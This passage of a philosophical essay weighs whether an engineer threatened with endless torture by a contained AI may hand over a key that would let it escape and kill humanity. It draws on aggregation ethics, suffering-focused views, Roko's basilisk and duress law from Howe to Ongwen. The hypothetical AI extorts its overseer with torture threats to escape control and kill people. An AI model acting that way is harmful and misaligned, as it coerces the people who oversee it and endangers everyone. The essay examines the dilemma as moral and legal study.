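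If the water becomes merely uncomfortable at 110 degrees, there are 9,000 steps, and the last one involves 100<sup>9,000</sup>, or 10<sup>18,000</sup>, people, far more than will ever live. So the argument may be sound without proving that slight discomfort for everyone who will ever live would outweigh one person's torture. But the engineer would be causing deaths, and it should take far fewer deaths than uncomfortable baths to be as bad as a long torture.

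Taking a year off an endless torture leaves it endless, so no series of such small steps makes it finite. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about the dust specks and still think that endless torture is worse than 8 billion deaths.

A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that harms may not add up like this, just as a trillion radio waves cannot dislodge an electron that a single gamma ray can. The analogy may explain why a trillion specks would not put anyone in agony, which nobody disputes, but physics does not determine whether they would be worse overall.

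### Comparing people one at a time

Refusing to add up different people's losses helps the engineer's argument, though it might seem to protect humanity from it. The philosopher John Taurek rejected such addition in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). Suppose someone has enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, to give everyone an equal chance, since none of the five stands to lose more than one life. For the same reason, he thought, no number of people with mild headaches adds up to anyone having a migraine.

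The engineer would lose more than any other single person, and if Taurek is right, it doesn't matter that there are 8 billion others. Taurek also thought that people may put themselves first. Parfit (1978) notes in *Innumerate ethics* that Taurek would let us relieve our own minor pain rather than a stranger's agony, and that on Taurek's view, a bystander has to help the stranger instead of us only if we would have to do so ourselves. So if the engineer may sacrifice humanity to save herself, a bystander with nothing to lose may do it for her, which few people would accept. Parfit replied to Taurek that numbers count because everyone matters equally, since each additional person has a claim of their own.

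T. M. Scanlon also compares individuals one at a time in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would mean interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as his. Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally serious complaints, but a single death seems less bad than endless torture. If we compare complaints only by how much each person would lose, the engineer threatened with that torture has the strongest one.

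However, under Scanlon's theory, whether an act is wrong depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it, and people can object to more than the size of a loss. A principle that let anyone sacrifice everyone else under a bad enough threat would make everyone's survival depend on whoever an AI could most easily frighten. The cases of the drug and the transmitter room are also about whom to rescue, whereas the engineer would be giving the AI the means to kill.

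### One soul against everyone

In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the philosopher William James imagined a world better than any utopia, in which millions would be permanently happy on condition that "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" led a life of lonely torture. James thought we might feel an impulse to grab this happiness, but would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy it as the result of such a bargain.

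James was making a psychological point, that some moral feelings do not come from associating acts with pleasure and pain. He did not claim that one person's torture outweighs everyone else's happiness. So although the engineer becomes something like the lost soul if she refuses, his case does not by itself support giving in.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that our reactions to such cases are about totals. He discusses Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Some citizens leave when they learn this. Leaving doesn't help the child, so Mogensen thinks they are refusing to take part in a wrong. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her misery, but that saving her would still destroy it. He no longer feels that the city must be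 sacrificed. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that his intuition about James's case stays the same under this kind of change.

The engineer's situation is more like Mogensen's altered version. Humanity does not live off her pain and never agreed to any bargain. The AI has made everyone's death the condition for sparing her. Someone who finds James's bargain hideous can therefore still think that the engineer should refuse.

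In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a "utility monster" that gains so much more happiness from every sacrifice than other people lose that a rule of maximising total happiness would require sacrificing everyone to it. Most people take this as an objection to the rule. The AI's threat puts the engineer in a similar position, with pain in place of pleasure, since she could suffer so much that maximising total happiness minus suffering would require sacrificing everyone else to spare her.

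Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, thinks that replacing pleasure with pain matters. He imagines a "disutility monster" that suffers more whenever people who are already well off enjoy themselves. He finds it quite plausible that the monster would be justified in stopping those pleasures. He links this to Parfit's "compensation principle", under which a benefit to someone already well off cannot make up for a burden on somebody else.

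But the AI is demanding people's lives, not just optional pleasures like those in Vinding's example. Death is a burden too, and sparing the engineer would not compensate anyone for it. Parfit made an exception for benefits to people the burdened person loves, so an engineer whose children would survive might see her suffering as partly compensated, at least while she could still think about them.

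### Putting suffering first

Some moral philosophers would give the engineer's torture much more weight than the impartial sum does. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that we should put people's interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else. In his book, he supports this kind of priority by imagining a televised torture that billions of people enjoy watching. He holds that their pleasure could never justify it, however great, but that torturing one person to save a crowd from even worse torture is at least easier to defend. Since the act is the same in both cases, he infers that preventing suffering can justify acts that creating happiness cannot.

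Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, add that torture has a victim, while nobody is harmed if we fail to create a happy person. They also argue that if someone finds their pain unbearable and denies that anything could make up for it, others are in a poor position to insist it was worthwhile.

These are good reasons not to let the happiness of future people automatically outweigh torture. They are weaker against the claims of people already alive, who would also be victims. The engineer might also agree to suffer for them, which would remove the objection that she had not consented. But after a thousand years she might bitterly reject that decision, and Knutsson and Vinding would take her later judgement seriously.

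Mogensen shows how ordinary premises can lead to an extreme view of this kind. Suppose that ten billion lives of torture are worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living. Then even one life of torture must be worse than any number of those mildly bad lives. If a thousand mildly bad lives were at least as bad as one life of torture, ten trillion would be at least as bad as ten billion lives of torture, which contradicts the assumption.

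Suppose also that enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs the happy ones too. A world in which the engineer suffers forever, however many others live happily in it, would then be worse than a world with no people.

The proof assumes that we can rank any two populations, that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. One way to avoid it is to hold that some lives are so good that a single one could justify any number of mildly bad lives.

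Mogensen thinks the conclusion's most serious problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since someone will probably live a tortured life if humanity continues. A defender could reply that only a life of almost unimaginable misery is bad enough to count, and that perhaps nobody will ever live one. This reply doesn't apply to the AI's threat, because endless torture is bad enough on any version of the view. Another reply is that ranking outcomes does not by itself tell us what to do. Southan's *Summary* of the paper mentions two reasons for preserving humanity that do not depend on the balance of happiness and suffering. Samuel Scheffler has argued that humanity's continuation may give meaning to our lives, and Johann Frick suggests that humanity may be valuable in itself.

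Yudkowsky objects to any ranking in which one kind of harm always comes first. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must put preventing harm to humans above their other laws. Yudkowsky recalls Peter Norvig's remark that if this priority were absolute, the robots would never show any sign of the other laws, because every act has some tiny chance of harming a human. Someone who gave preventing extreme suffering the same priority would in practice never act on any other value.

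A suffering-focused view also need not favour handing over the key. Knutsson and Vinding point out that many such views include rights or rules against killing. Even someone who wanted only to minimise extreme suffering would have to count the people the AI might torture once it had power, and two such victims would be enough to make refusing the better choice.

### How much is lost with humanity

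Parfit thought that most people underestimate how bad extinction would be. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last for an extremely long time.

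Some philosophers would answer that if there were no future people, there would be nobody for whom extinction was worse. Parfit (2017) called the principles behind this answer deeply mistaken. He thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what people could achieve over the next million or billion years.

Southan cites Toby Newberry's estimate that we should expect at least 10<sup>25</sup> future people, even on conservative assumptions. If each lived for 80 good years, they would have 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> good years in total. At the earlier exchange rate, losing those years would be as bad as 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> years of torture. This is far more than 3.2 billion years, but endless torture would still exceed it.

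Comparing total losses doesn't work if the future is infinite. If the universe allows an AI to torture someone forever, it may also allow humanity to live forever, and both losses are then infinite. But we can still compare them year by year. Suppose that 8 billion people at a time would go on living good lives. Each year of torture is as bad as losing 100 good years, while each year without humanity means losing 8 billion good years. Humanity's loss is 80 million times as great, however many years we count.

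The engineer could reply that an AI might keep one body alive forever even if no civilisation could last that long. But she cannot be certain that humanity would die out, and even a slight chance that it would last forever makes the expected value of H infinite. If she ignores that chance because it is small, she should also consider ignoring any small chance that the torture would never end. The simple argument that T must exceed H works only if the torture can last forever and humanity cannot.

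### Whether she may put herself first

Most people do not give everyone's interests equal weight. They buy things they could do without, although the money might have saved a stranger's life, and few would call this murder. Scheffler defended a permission of this kind in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He proposed that people may give their own interests up to M times as much weight as other people's. They may choose a worse overall outcome unless it is worse by more than M times what they would lose by choosing the best one.

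Suppose the engineer's torture is finite and as bad as a million deaths. Handing over the key would cause 8 billion deaths, so Scheffler's permission allows it only if the multiplier M is about 8,000 or more. An M that large would also permit people to let thousands of strangers die to save their own lives. If the torture is infinitely bad and humanity's loss is finite, M makes no difference, because her torture already outweighs humanity's loss when both are counted impartially.

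The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that the permission does not distinguish between failing to help and doing harm. If it lets a man keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, it apparently also lets him kill a stranger to get $10,000. Scheffler later considered restricting the permission to exclude doing harm. The restricted version fits what most people believe, but it would not cover the engineer, since she would be doing something that leads to everyone's death.

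Self-defence would not justify the engineer in handing over the key either, because the people who would die are not attacking her. Jeff McMahan notes in *The Ethics of Killing* that most people accept killing in self-defence and in some wars. He thinks the most contentious cases may be those in which killing someone would simply promote the greater good, for example by saving many others. The engineer would be helping to kill many people to save one, which is harder to defend than killing one to save many.

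### Who would be doing the harm

The engineer might answer that she would only be handing over a key, and that the AI would do the killing. Bernard Williams discussed harm that depends on someone else's decision in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty people shot. The captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one of them.

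Williams thought that Jim should probably accept. But he rejected the utilitarian idea that Jim would be as responsible for the twenty deaths if he refused as for the one death if he accepted. In Williams's view, each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

If the engineer refuses, her torture will be the AI's doing. If she complies, the killing will also be the AI's doing, but it will use something she gave it knowing what would happen. She would be more like a bank clerk who opens the vault for robbers than a bystander. Williams's distinction therefore favours refusing, though less strongly than if she had to kill people herself.

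Williams's "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976) gives her some support. It argues that it can be unreasonable to expect someone to give up whatever gives them any interest in living at all for the sake of the impartial good. Endless torture would take this away about as completely as anything could. But 8 billion other people also have reasons to live, and they did not give her the right to trade their lives for hers.

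Immanuel Kant described a closer parallel in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A prince wants to destroy an honourable man, and threatens to hang one of his subjects unless he gives false evidence against the man. Kant thinks the subject might not dare to say whether he would refuse, but would have to admit that he could, because he is aware that he ought to. By giving in, the subject would, like the engineer, give a powerful threatener the means to harm an innocent person. If he may not do this to one man to save his own life, it is hard to see how the engineer may do it to everyone to save herself.

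Hanging is over quickly, however, and someone might think that morality can demand that a person give up their life but not that they endure endless torture. Kant would disagree, because he thinks a larger threat does not make giving false evidence permissible. Others could reasonably hold that a person may betray one innocent man to escape endless torture, because they would avoid so much more harm than they caused. That position becomes much harder to defend as the number of innocent people grows. Kant's inference from "ought" to "can" is also doubtful when torture continues until people break, which affects whether we could excuse the engineer for giving in.

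### Three versions of the threat

The moral case for giving in depends heavily on who faces the torture and who would die to prevent it.

| Whom the AI threatens | Who would die if the agent gave in | How far the two groups overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | All of humanity | Only the engineer is in both |
| A million copies of Dave | All of humanity | Hardly at all |
| All of humanity | All of humanity | Completely |

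When the AI threatens only the engineer, giving in would sacrifice billions of people for her safety without their agreement. The impartial argument would justify this only if her torture could last forever, humanity could not, and a large enough total overrode everyone's claim not to be killed. Her case is stronger if we compare her loss with each other person's separately, but that comparison leaves out what she would be doing to them. So giving in would probably be wrong, although by refusing she would bear more than morality normally requires of anyone.

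Dave's refusal would hurt other people. If Armstrong's AI tortures four million copies for a thousand years each, that makes 4 billion years of torture, which is as bad as losing 400 billion good years at the earlier exchange rate. If Dave released the AI, people now alive would lose 320 billion good years. By this calculation, releasing it would do less harm than refusing, if we leave out future generations.

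But if the copies also "get a vote", as the commenter on Armstrong's puzzle put it, then they have all refused along with Dave. This makes them more like volunteers than like James's lost soul, who never had a choice. However, many of them might regret refusing after a century of torture, and if the AI makes only rough copies, some may vote to give in.

A vote among the copies would not justify sacrificing humanity either. Even if Dave and his copies all wanted to release the AI, they would be a few million people deciding the fate of 8 billion others, who should get a vote too. Alexander suggests that identical copies may share a single stream of experience, but this does not clearly favour either side. It might reduce the millions of votes to one, but it would also reduce the suffering to that of one person.

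The AI could instead threaten to torture everyone forever unless the engineer lets it kill them all painlessly. Giving in would then not sacrifice some people for others, because the people killed would be the same people who would be spared the torture. Vinding cites Seana Shiffrin's principle that one may harm someone without their consent to prevent a greater harm to them, but not to give them a pure benefit. By this principle, the engineer may hand over the key if the threat is real and the AI will keep its word.

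The impartial sum and the comparison of individual complaints both support giving in here, and so would most suffering-focused views. Some people might still prefer to risk the torture, and she should ask them if she can. Future generations would lose the chance to exist, but that would hardly be a loss to them if the AI would torture them too.

An AI could also threaten more than one person but not everyone. If the torture is finite and 1,000 times as bad as death, giving in does less total harm once the AI threatens more than 8 million people, or a thousandth of humanity. Anyone who thinks it is worse to help kill people than to fail to protect them will set that threshold higher, but there is no obvious way to decide how much higher.

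### When the punishment is only hypothetical

Someone who fears the basilisk has much less evidence of danger than the engineer does, but what they do in response may put other people at real risk. Suppose a programmer takes a job speeding up work on a powerful AI that could well escape human control, hoping that a future AI will spare him for it. If his work raises the chance of human extinction by just one in a billion, the expected harm is

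8 billion × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 deaths.

A rival AI might punish him for helping, so he does not know whether taking the job makes him safer or less safe, but he has reason to think it endangers everyone else.

Under ordinary morality, people may take strange precautions as long as any harm falls only on themselves. A driver who suspects that a demon punishes slow drivers may buy a lucky charm, but he may not speed past a school. We might blame him less if he is sincere, but the children still have no reason to accept the risk. Stronger evidence of the demon would make his fear more reasonable without automatically giving him the right to endanger them.

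What the imagined AI demands also matters. In Roko's original scenario, the AI demanded that people give money to reduce risks to human survival. Donating to that cause out of fear is not wrong, although the fear may be unfounded. But the programmer, by his own estimate, is helping to build something that may kill everyone, and a punishment he has only imagined cannot justify that.

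## Whether a person who gave in could be excused

Even if the engineer was wrong to hand over the key, she might have an excuse. Someone who offers an excuse admits that they acted wrongly but claims to be blameless, or less to blame than usual, whereas someone who offers a justification claims that they acted permissibly.

If the AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to judge her. So suppose her colleagues regain control after it has killed a million people, and she is alive to answer for what she did.

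### Pressure that nobody could bear

Aristotle discussed wrongdoing under threat in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought an act was fully compulsory only if its cause lay outside the person, as when a whirlwind carries someone away. If the AI seized the engineer's hand and pressed it to a fingerprint reader, she would not have acted. But if she hands over the key because she is afraid, she is more like a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but the captain does choose it at the time. Aristotle called such acts "mixed" and thought they were closer to voluntary than involuntary.

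The engineer therefore cannot escape blame just by saying that the AI made her do it. But Aristotle also thought that we pardon people who do wrong under pressure too strong for human nature. He added that a person should refuse to do some things even if the alternative is the most painful death. His example was Alcmaeon, who killed his mother in a lost play by Euripides. Aristotle found his excuse absurd, which was apparently that he had to escape his father's curse.

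A person who gives in may be pardoned if the threat was more than anyone could bear, but she may still have had a duty to refuse if the deed was terrible enough. No human being could bear endless torture, which suggests that we should pardon the engineer. But if killing one's mother is too terrible to be excused this way, helping to kill everybody surely is too.

Even the most painful death comes to an end, which makes Aristotle's remarks easier to reconcile. People have died under torture without giving in, so he could demand the same of Alcmaeon without demanding the impossible. He did not consider torture that goes on until the victim breaks, and it makes little sense to blame someone for failing to do what nobody could do. But this helps excuse the engineer only if the torture has already broken her. If she gives in as soon as she hears the threat, she gives in to fear rather than pain,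 and many people have withstood terrible fear.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set a stricter condition in "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973). He argued that a threat relieves someone of responsibility only if they cannot defy it because their desire to escape the penalty is too strong for them to control. On this account, someone who calmly decides that their wallet is not worth dying for is still responsible for handing it over, even though the choice was reasonable.

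Two engineers might hand over the key after hearing the same threat. One compares the torture with human extinction and decides to save herself. The other wants to refuse, but terror overwhelms her. Frankfurt's account would excuse only the second engineer, even though an observer might see no difference between them and she might not be sure herself whether she could have held out a little longer. His account also seems to excuse timid people more often than brave ones, because there are more threats that timid people are unable to defy. Most legal systems avoid this result by comparing the accused with an ordinary person.

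### Duress as a defence to killing

In England, a person who kills under threat commits murder, however frightened they were. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided the leading case, *R v Howe*, in 1987. According to E-Law Resources' *R v Howe & Bannister*, a man called Murray drove Howe, Bannister and others to a public lavatory, where members of the group tortured a man called Elgar. Howe and Bannister kicked and punched him after Murray said they would otherwise get similar treatment, and another man then strangled him. The next night, Murray ordered Howe and Bannister to strangle a 19-year-old called Pollitt, and they did.

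The judges ruled that duress is no defence to murder, either for the killer or for someone who helps. They overruled *Lynch*, a 1975 decision that had allowed helpers to plead duress. The engineer therefore could not rely on duress, even though the AI did the killing.

Their main reason was the sanctity of human life. Lord Griffiths said that nobody has a right to take an innocent life, even to save their own. Two centuries earlier, the jurist William Blackstone had written that a man under threat "ought rather to die himself than escape by the murder of an innocent".

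The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen argued that if threats excused crimes, criminals could protect their agents from punishment by threatening them. This resembles the argument for refusing threats as a policy, since a threat is more useful to the person making it if the victim has less to lose by giving in. But the prospect of prison would hardly influence someone who expected endless torture, so punishing the engineer would do little to help the next person in her position refuse.

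Australia's federal government has rejected the English rule that duress is no defence to murder. According to its Attorney-General's Department, a law-reform committee found no principled reason to exclude murder from the defence, and the government agreed. The committee thought it was enough to require that the person reasonably believed the threat and responded to it reasonably.

### Erdemović and the firing squad

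Dražen Erdemović, a lance corporal in the Bosnian Serb Army, admitted killing between 10 and 100 Bosnian Muslim men as part of a firing squad near Srebrenica in July 1995 (Rowe, 1998, *Duress as a defence to war crimes after Erdemović*). About 1,200 unarmed civilians died in the massacre. Erdemović said his commander had threatened to kill him if he refused to take part.

Erdemović's case went to the ICTY, the international tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia. In October 1997 its appeal judges found no settled international rule on whether duress could excuse a soldier who killed innocent people. They decided by three votes to two that duress could not be a complete defence, though it could reduce the sentence. Erdemović then entered a new plea and received five years in prison.

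Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, who gave reasons for the majority's view, considered an Italian case in which a court acquitted a man called Masetti, who had organised the execution of two partisans on his commander's orders. The court reasoned that others would have shot the partisans even if Masetti had given up his own life. McDonald and Vohrah rejected an exception for such cases because they did not want courts to weigh one life against another. They also thought it inconsistent to excuse people only when refusing would save nobody, since expecting them to die is just as unrealistic when refusing would save somebody.

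They denied that their rule required heroism. A court could allow for human weakness by reducing the punishment, sometimes to nothing. That would not help the engineer much in England, where murder carries a mandatory life sentence.

*Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997) argued that the ordinary rule on duress should also apply to killing. Under that rule, the accused must have faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb, with no adequate way to avert it. The crime must not have been disproportionate to the threatened harm, and the accused must not have brought the situation on themselves.

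Cassese thought that someone who killed an innocent person to save their own life might never meet the requirement of proportion, but that they might if the victim was going to die anyway. He imagined a starving prisoner whose guards threaten to gouge out his eyes unless he kills another inmate, whom they will soon beat to death regardless. A hero might accept a bullet, but Cassese doubted that we could call the prisoner a criminal for refusing to lose his eyes. He also objected that even a token sentence would imply that the prisoner should have acted differently.

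Cassese's example supports the idea that some threats are harder to defy than a threat of death, and endless torture is an obvious candidate. But the engineer's victims, unlike the prisoner's, would have lived if she had refused. Her case would be closer to the prisoner's if the AI were about to break the lock itself and wanted the key only to save an hour. Even then, she would need good evidence that it could break the lock.

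His objection to token sentences is also weaker in her case. If she could have saved everyone by refusing, it is fair to tell her she should have refused. A court could do this by convicting her, and could recognise how much the AI had demanded of her by imposing little or no punishment. That seems to suit her case better than that of someone like Masetti, whose refusal would have saved nobody.

### Reasonable firmness

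Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute for American states to adapt, sets a more generous test. According to the encyclopedia entry *Excuse*, it excuses someone who gave in to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". The section makes no exception for murder, but few states have adopted it without reservation.

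The drafters argued that it would be hypocritical to condemn people for failing a test that their judges could not promise to pass. Hawaii's version has a similar rationale, according to commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature, that criminal law should not condemn what most people would do.

This test does not require the threatened harm to be imminent. New Jersey's highest court adopted a similar standard in the case of a chiropractor who said a gangster had frightened him into filing false medical claims. The old rule covered little more than an immediate threat of deadly force. According to LexPlug's *State v. Toscano*, the court thought the old rule did not allow for prolonged pressure that wears people down, or for threats from which the police could not realistically protect them. New York's version kept the word "imminent".

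An engineer's timidity would not excuse her for giving in, because she is compared with a person of reasonable firmness. But she has an excuse if nearly everybody would have given in at the same point, even though a few extraordinary people might have held out.

### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), was the first written international code to include duress, in Article 31(1)(d). *The Defence of Duress* (Lubaale, 2025) explains that the accused must have faced a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm. They must have acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, and must not have intended to cause a greater harm than the one they sought to avoid. The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the accused's control, so the engineer's plea would not depend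 on whether an AI counts as a person.

Dominic Ongwen was the first defendant to test the article. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, had abducted him when he was about nine or ten, and he rose to command a brigade. He said constant threats of death had forced him to commit his crimes. The judges convicted him on 61 counts in 2021. They found that he had not been under such a threat when he committed the crimes, partly because of his high rank and his chances to escape. They also held that the threatened harm must be due "sufficiently soon" and that the threat must actually exist, not just in the mind of the accused. The appeal judges agreed in 2022.

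In 2024, the court also rejected a plea of duress from Al Hassan, who had helped run the Islamic police while armed groups occupied Timbuktu, in Mali. Judge Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua dissented. He thought a danger could be imminent if it might become real at any time, and that judges should consider how the danger looked to the accused.

Lubaale finds Mindua's reasoning thin but agrees that the court's rule on timing is too strict. English judges justify a similar rule by saying that someone who has time should go to the police, but Lubaale replies that this doesn't help people the police cannot protect. The requirement to act reasonably already excludes people who ignored a safe way out.

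### The engineer's plea and the programmer's

The programmer from the earlier example took a job speeding up work on a dangerous AI because he feared the basilisk. Suppose this AI also killed people, and he too pleads duress.

| | The engineer, facing an AI that can torture her | The programmer, afraid of a future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm imminent? | Yes, if the torture was about to start | No |
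| Was there another way out? | Perhaps, if she could have destroyed the key | Yes, he could have turned down the job |
| Was the harm done in proportion? | Not if the torture would have ended, and probably not otherwise | No |
| Would an ordinary person have held firm? | Perhaps for a while, but not forever | Yes |

The threat to the engineer counts as imminent if the torture would start soon, even though most of it lies in the distant future. Destroying the key would have given her another way out, but only if the AI wanted nothing except the key.

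Proportion is the hardest condition for her to meet. Even if her endless torture would be worse, counted impartially, than everyone else's deaths, few judges would accept that as a reason to let her sacrifice them. She has one unusual argument under the Rome Statute, because its last condition concerns what she intended. If she sincerely believed that her torture would be the greater harm, she might meet that condition even if she was mistaken. She would still have to show that she had acted reasonably, and the judges in Ongwen's trial took that to include proportion. Lubaale notes that the ICC has never applied this part of the article to the facts of a case, because each plea failed at the first condition.

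Her best defense is under the Model Penal Code, and it gets stronger the longer the torture lasts. Most suspects in the Toledo records did not confess under torture of limited length, so a jury might expect her to hold out for an hour, but it could not expect her to hold out for a century. The jury would also ask why she still had the key by then, if she could have destroyed it at the start.

The programmer's plea is much weaker because nobody has threatened him. He has inferred a threat from an argument, and under the rule in Ongwen's case it isn't enough that he believed the threat was real. Mindua's approach would take his point of view into account, and the Model Penal Code would not require the harm to be imminent. He would still have to show that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, but most people who hear about the basilisk do nothing to help build it, including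 many who take acausal trade seriously.

He also had far more time than the engineer, who may have had a minute to decide while the AI controlled the building. He could have talked to a friend, seen a doctor or looked for a flaw in the argument, and he could have resigned on any working day. He couldn't show that taking the job made him any safer, either.

The programmer might say that he made an honest mistake, but he knew that his work might kill people and was mistaken only about what would happen to him if he refused. Aristotle excused some mistakes, such as that of a man who wounds someone with a spear because he thinks it has a button on its point, provided that he is sorry afterwards. That man, however, does not know he is doing anything dangerous.

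Sincere terror could still reduce his blame. If intrusive thoughts about the basilisk had taken over his life, he might be unable, in Frankfurt's sense, to defy the imagined threat. His excuse would then be illness rather than duress. That excuse would be more convincing if he had given away his savings in a panic than if he had done several years of skilled research.

### Taking the post

A person can be to blame for getting into a position where they are likely to give in. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober. The New York State Senate's *Duress* sets out a state law under which people lose the defence if they intentionally or recklessly put themselves where they will probably face duress. The ICC majority rejected Al Hassan's plea for a similar reason, as he had joined the armed groups as an adult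 who knew their goals. Ongwen had not chosen to join the rebels, who abducted him as a child.

The engineer took a job that protects people and that somebody had to do, so she is not much like someone who joins an armed group. If she had no reason to expect a threat, accepting the job was not reckless. It would have been reckless if she knew that the AI might try to extort the key and insisted on holding all of it herself, or hid that she panicked easily. Her employers would share the blame if they gave one person a complete key when they could have divided it.

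But even if she was not at fault in taking the post, she may have accepted a duty to withstand more than other people. German law can deny a full excuse to someone whose special legal position obliges them to face the danger. McDonald and Vohrah expected more fortitude from soldiers than from civilians, because soldiers know that their work may kill them. Someone who agrees to guard humanity's future has accepted a comparable duty, at least if she knew what she was guarding, while a passer-by who happened to find the key has not.

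How far this duty extends depends partly on what she agreed to. A soldier accepts the risk of death, but no ordinary contract covers endless torture. If her employers warned her of that risk and offered to let her destroy the key at the first sign of danger, she has little excuse for handing it over at the first threat. If they told her the AI was harmless and gave her no way to destroy the key, much of the blame belongs to them.

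The programmer might one day be in the engineer's place, with the AI he helped to build demanding a key from him. The danger would then be real and immediate, and he might be just as unable to resist. But he would have helped to create that danger, knowing that the AI might escape human control, so his plea of duress would be weaker than that of a colleague who had tried to stop the project.
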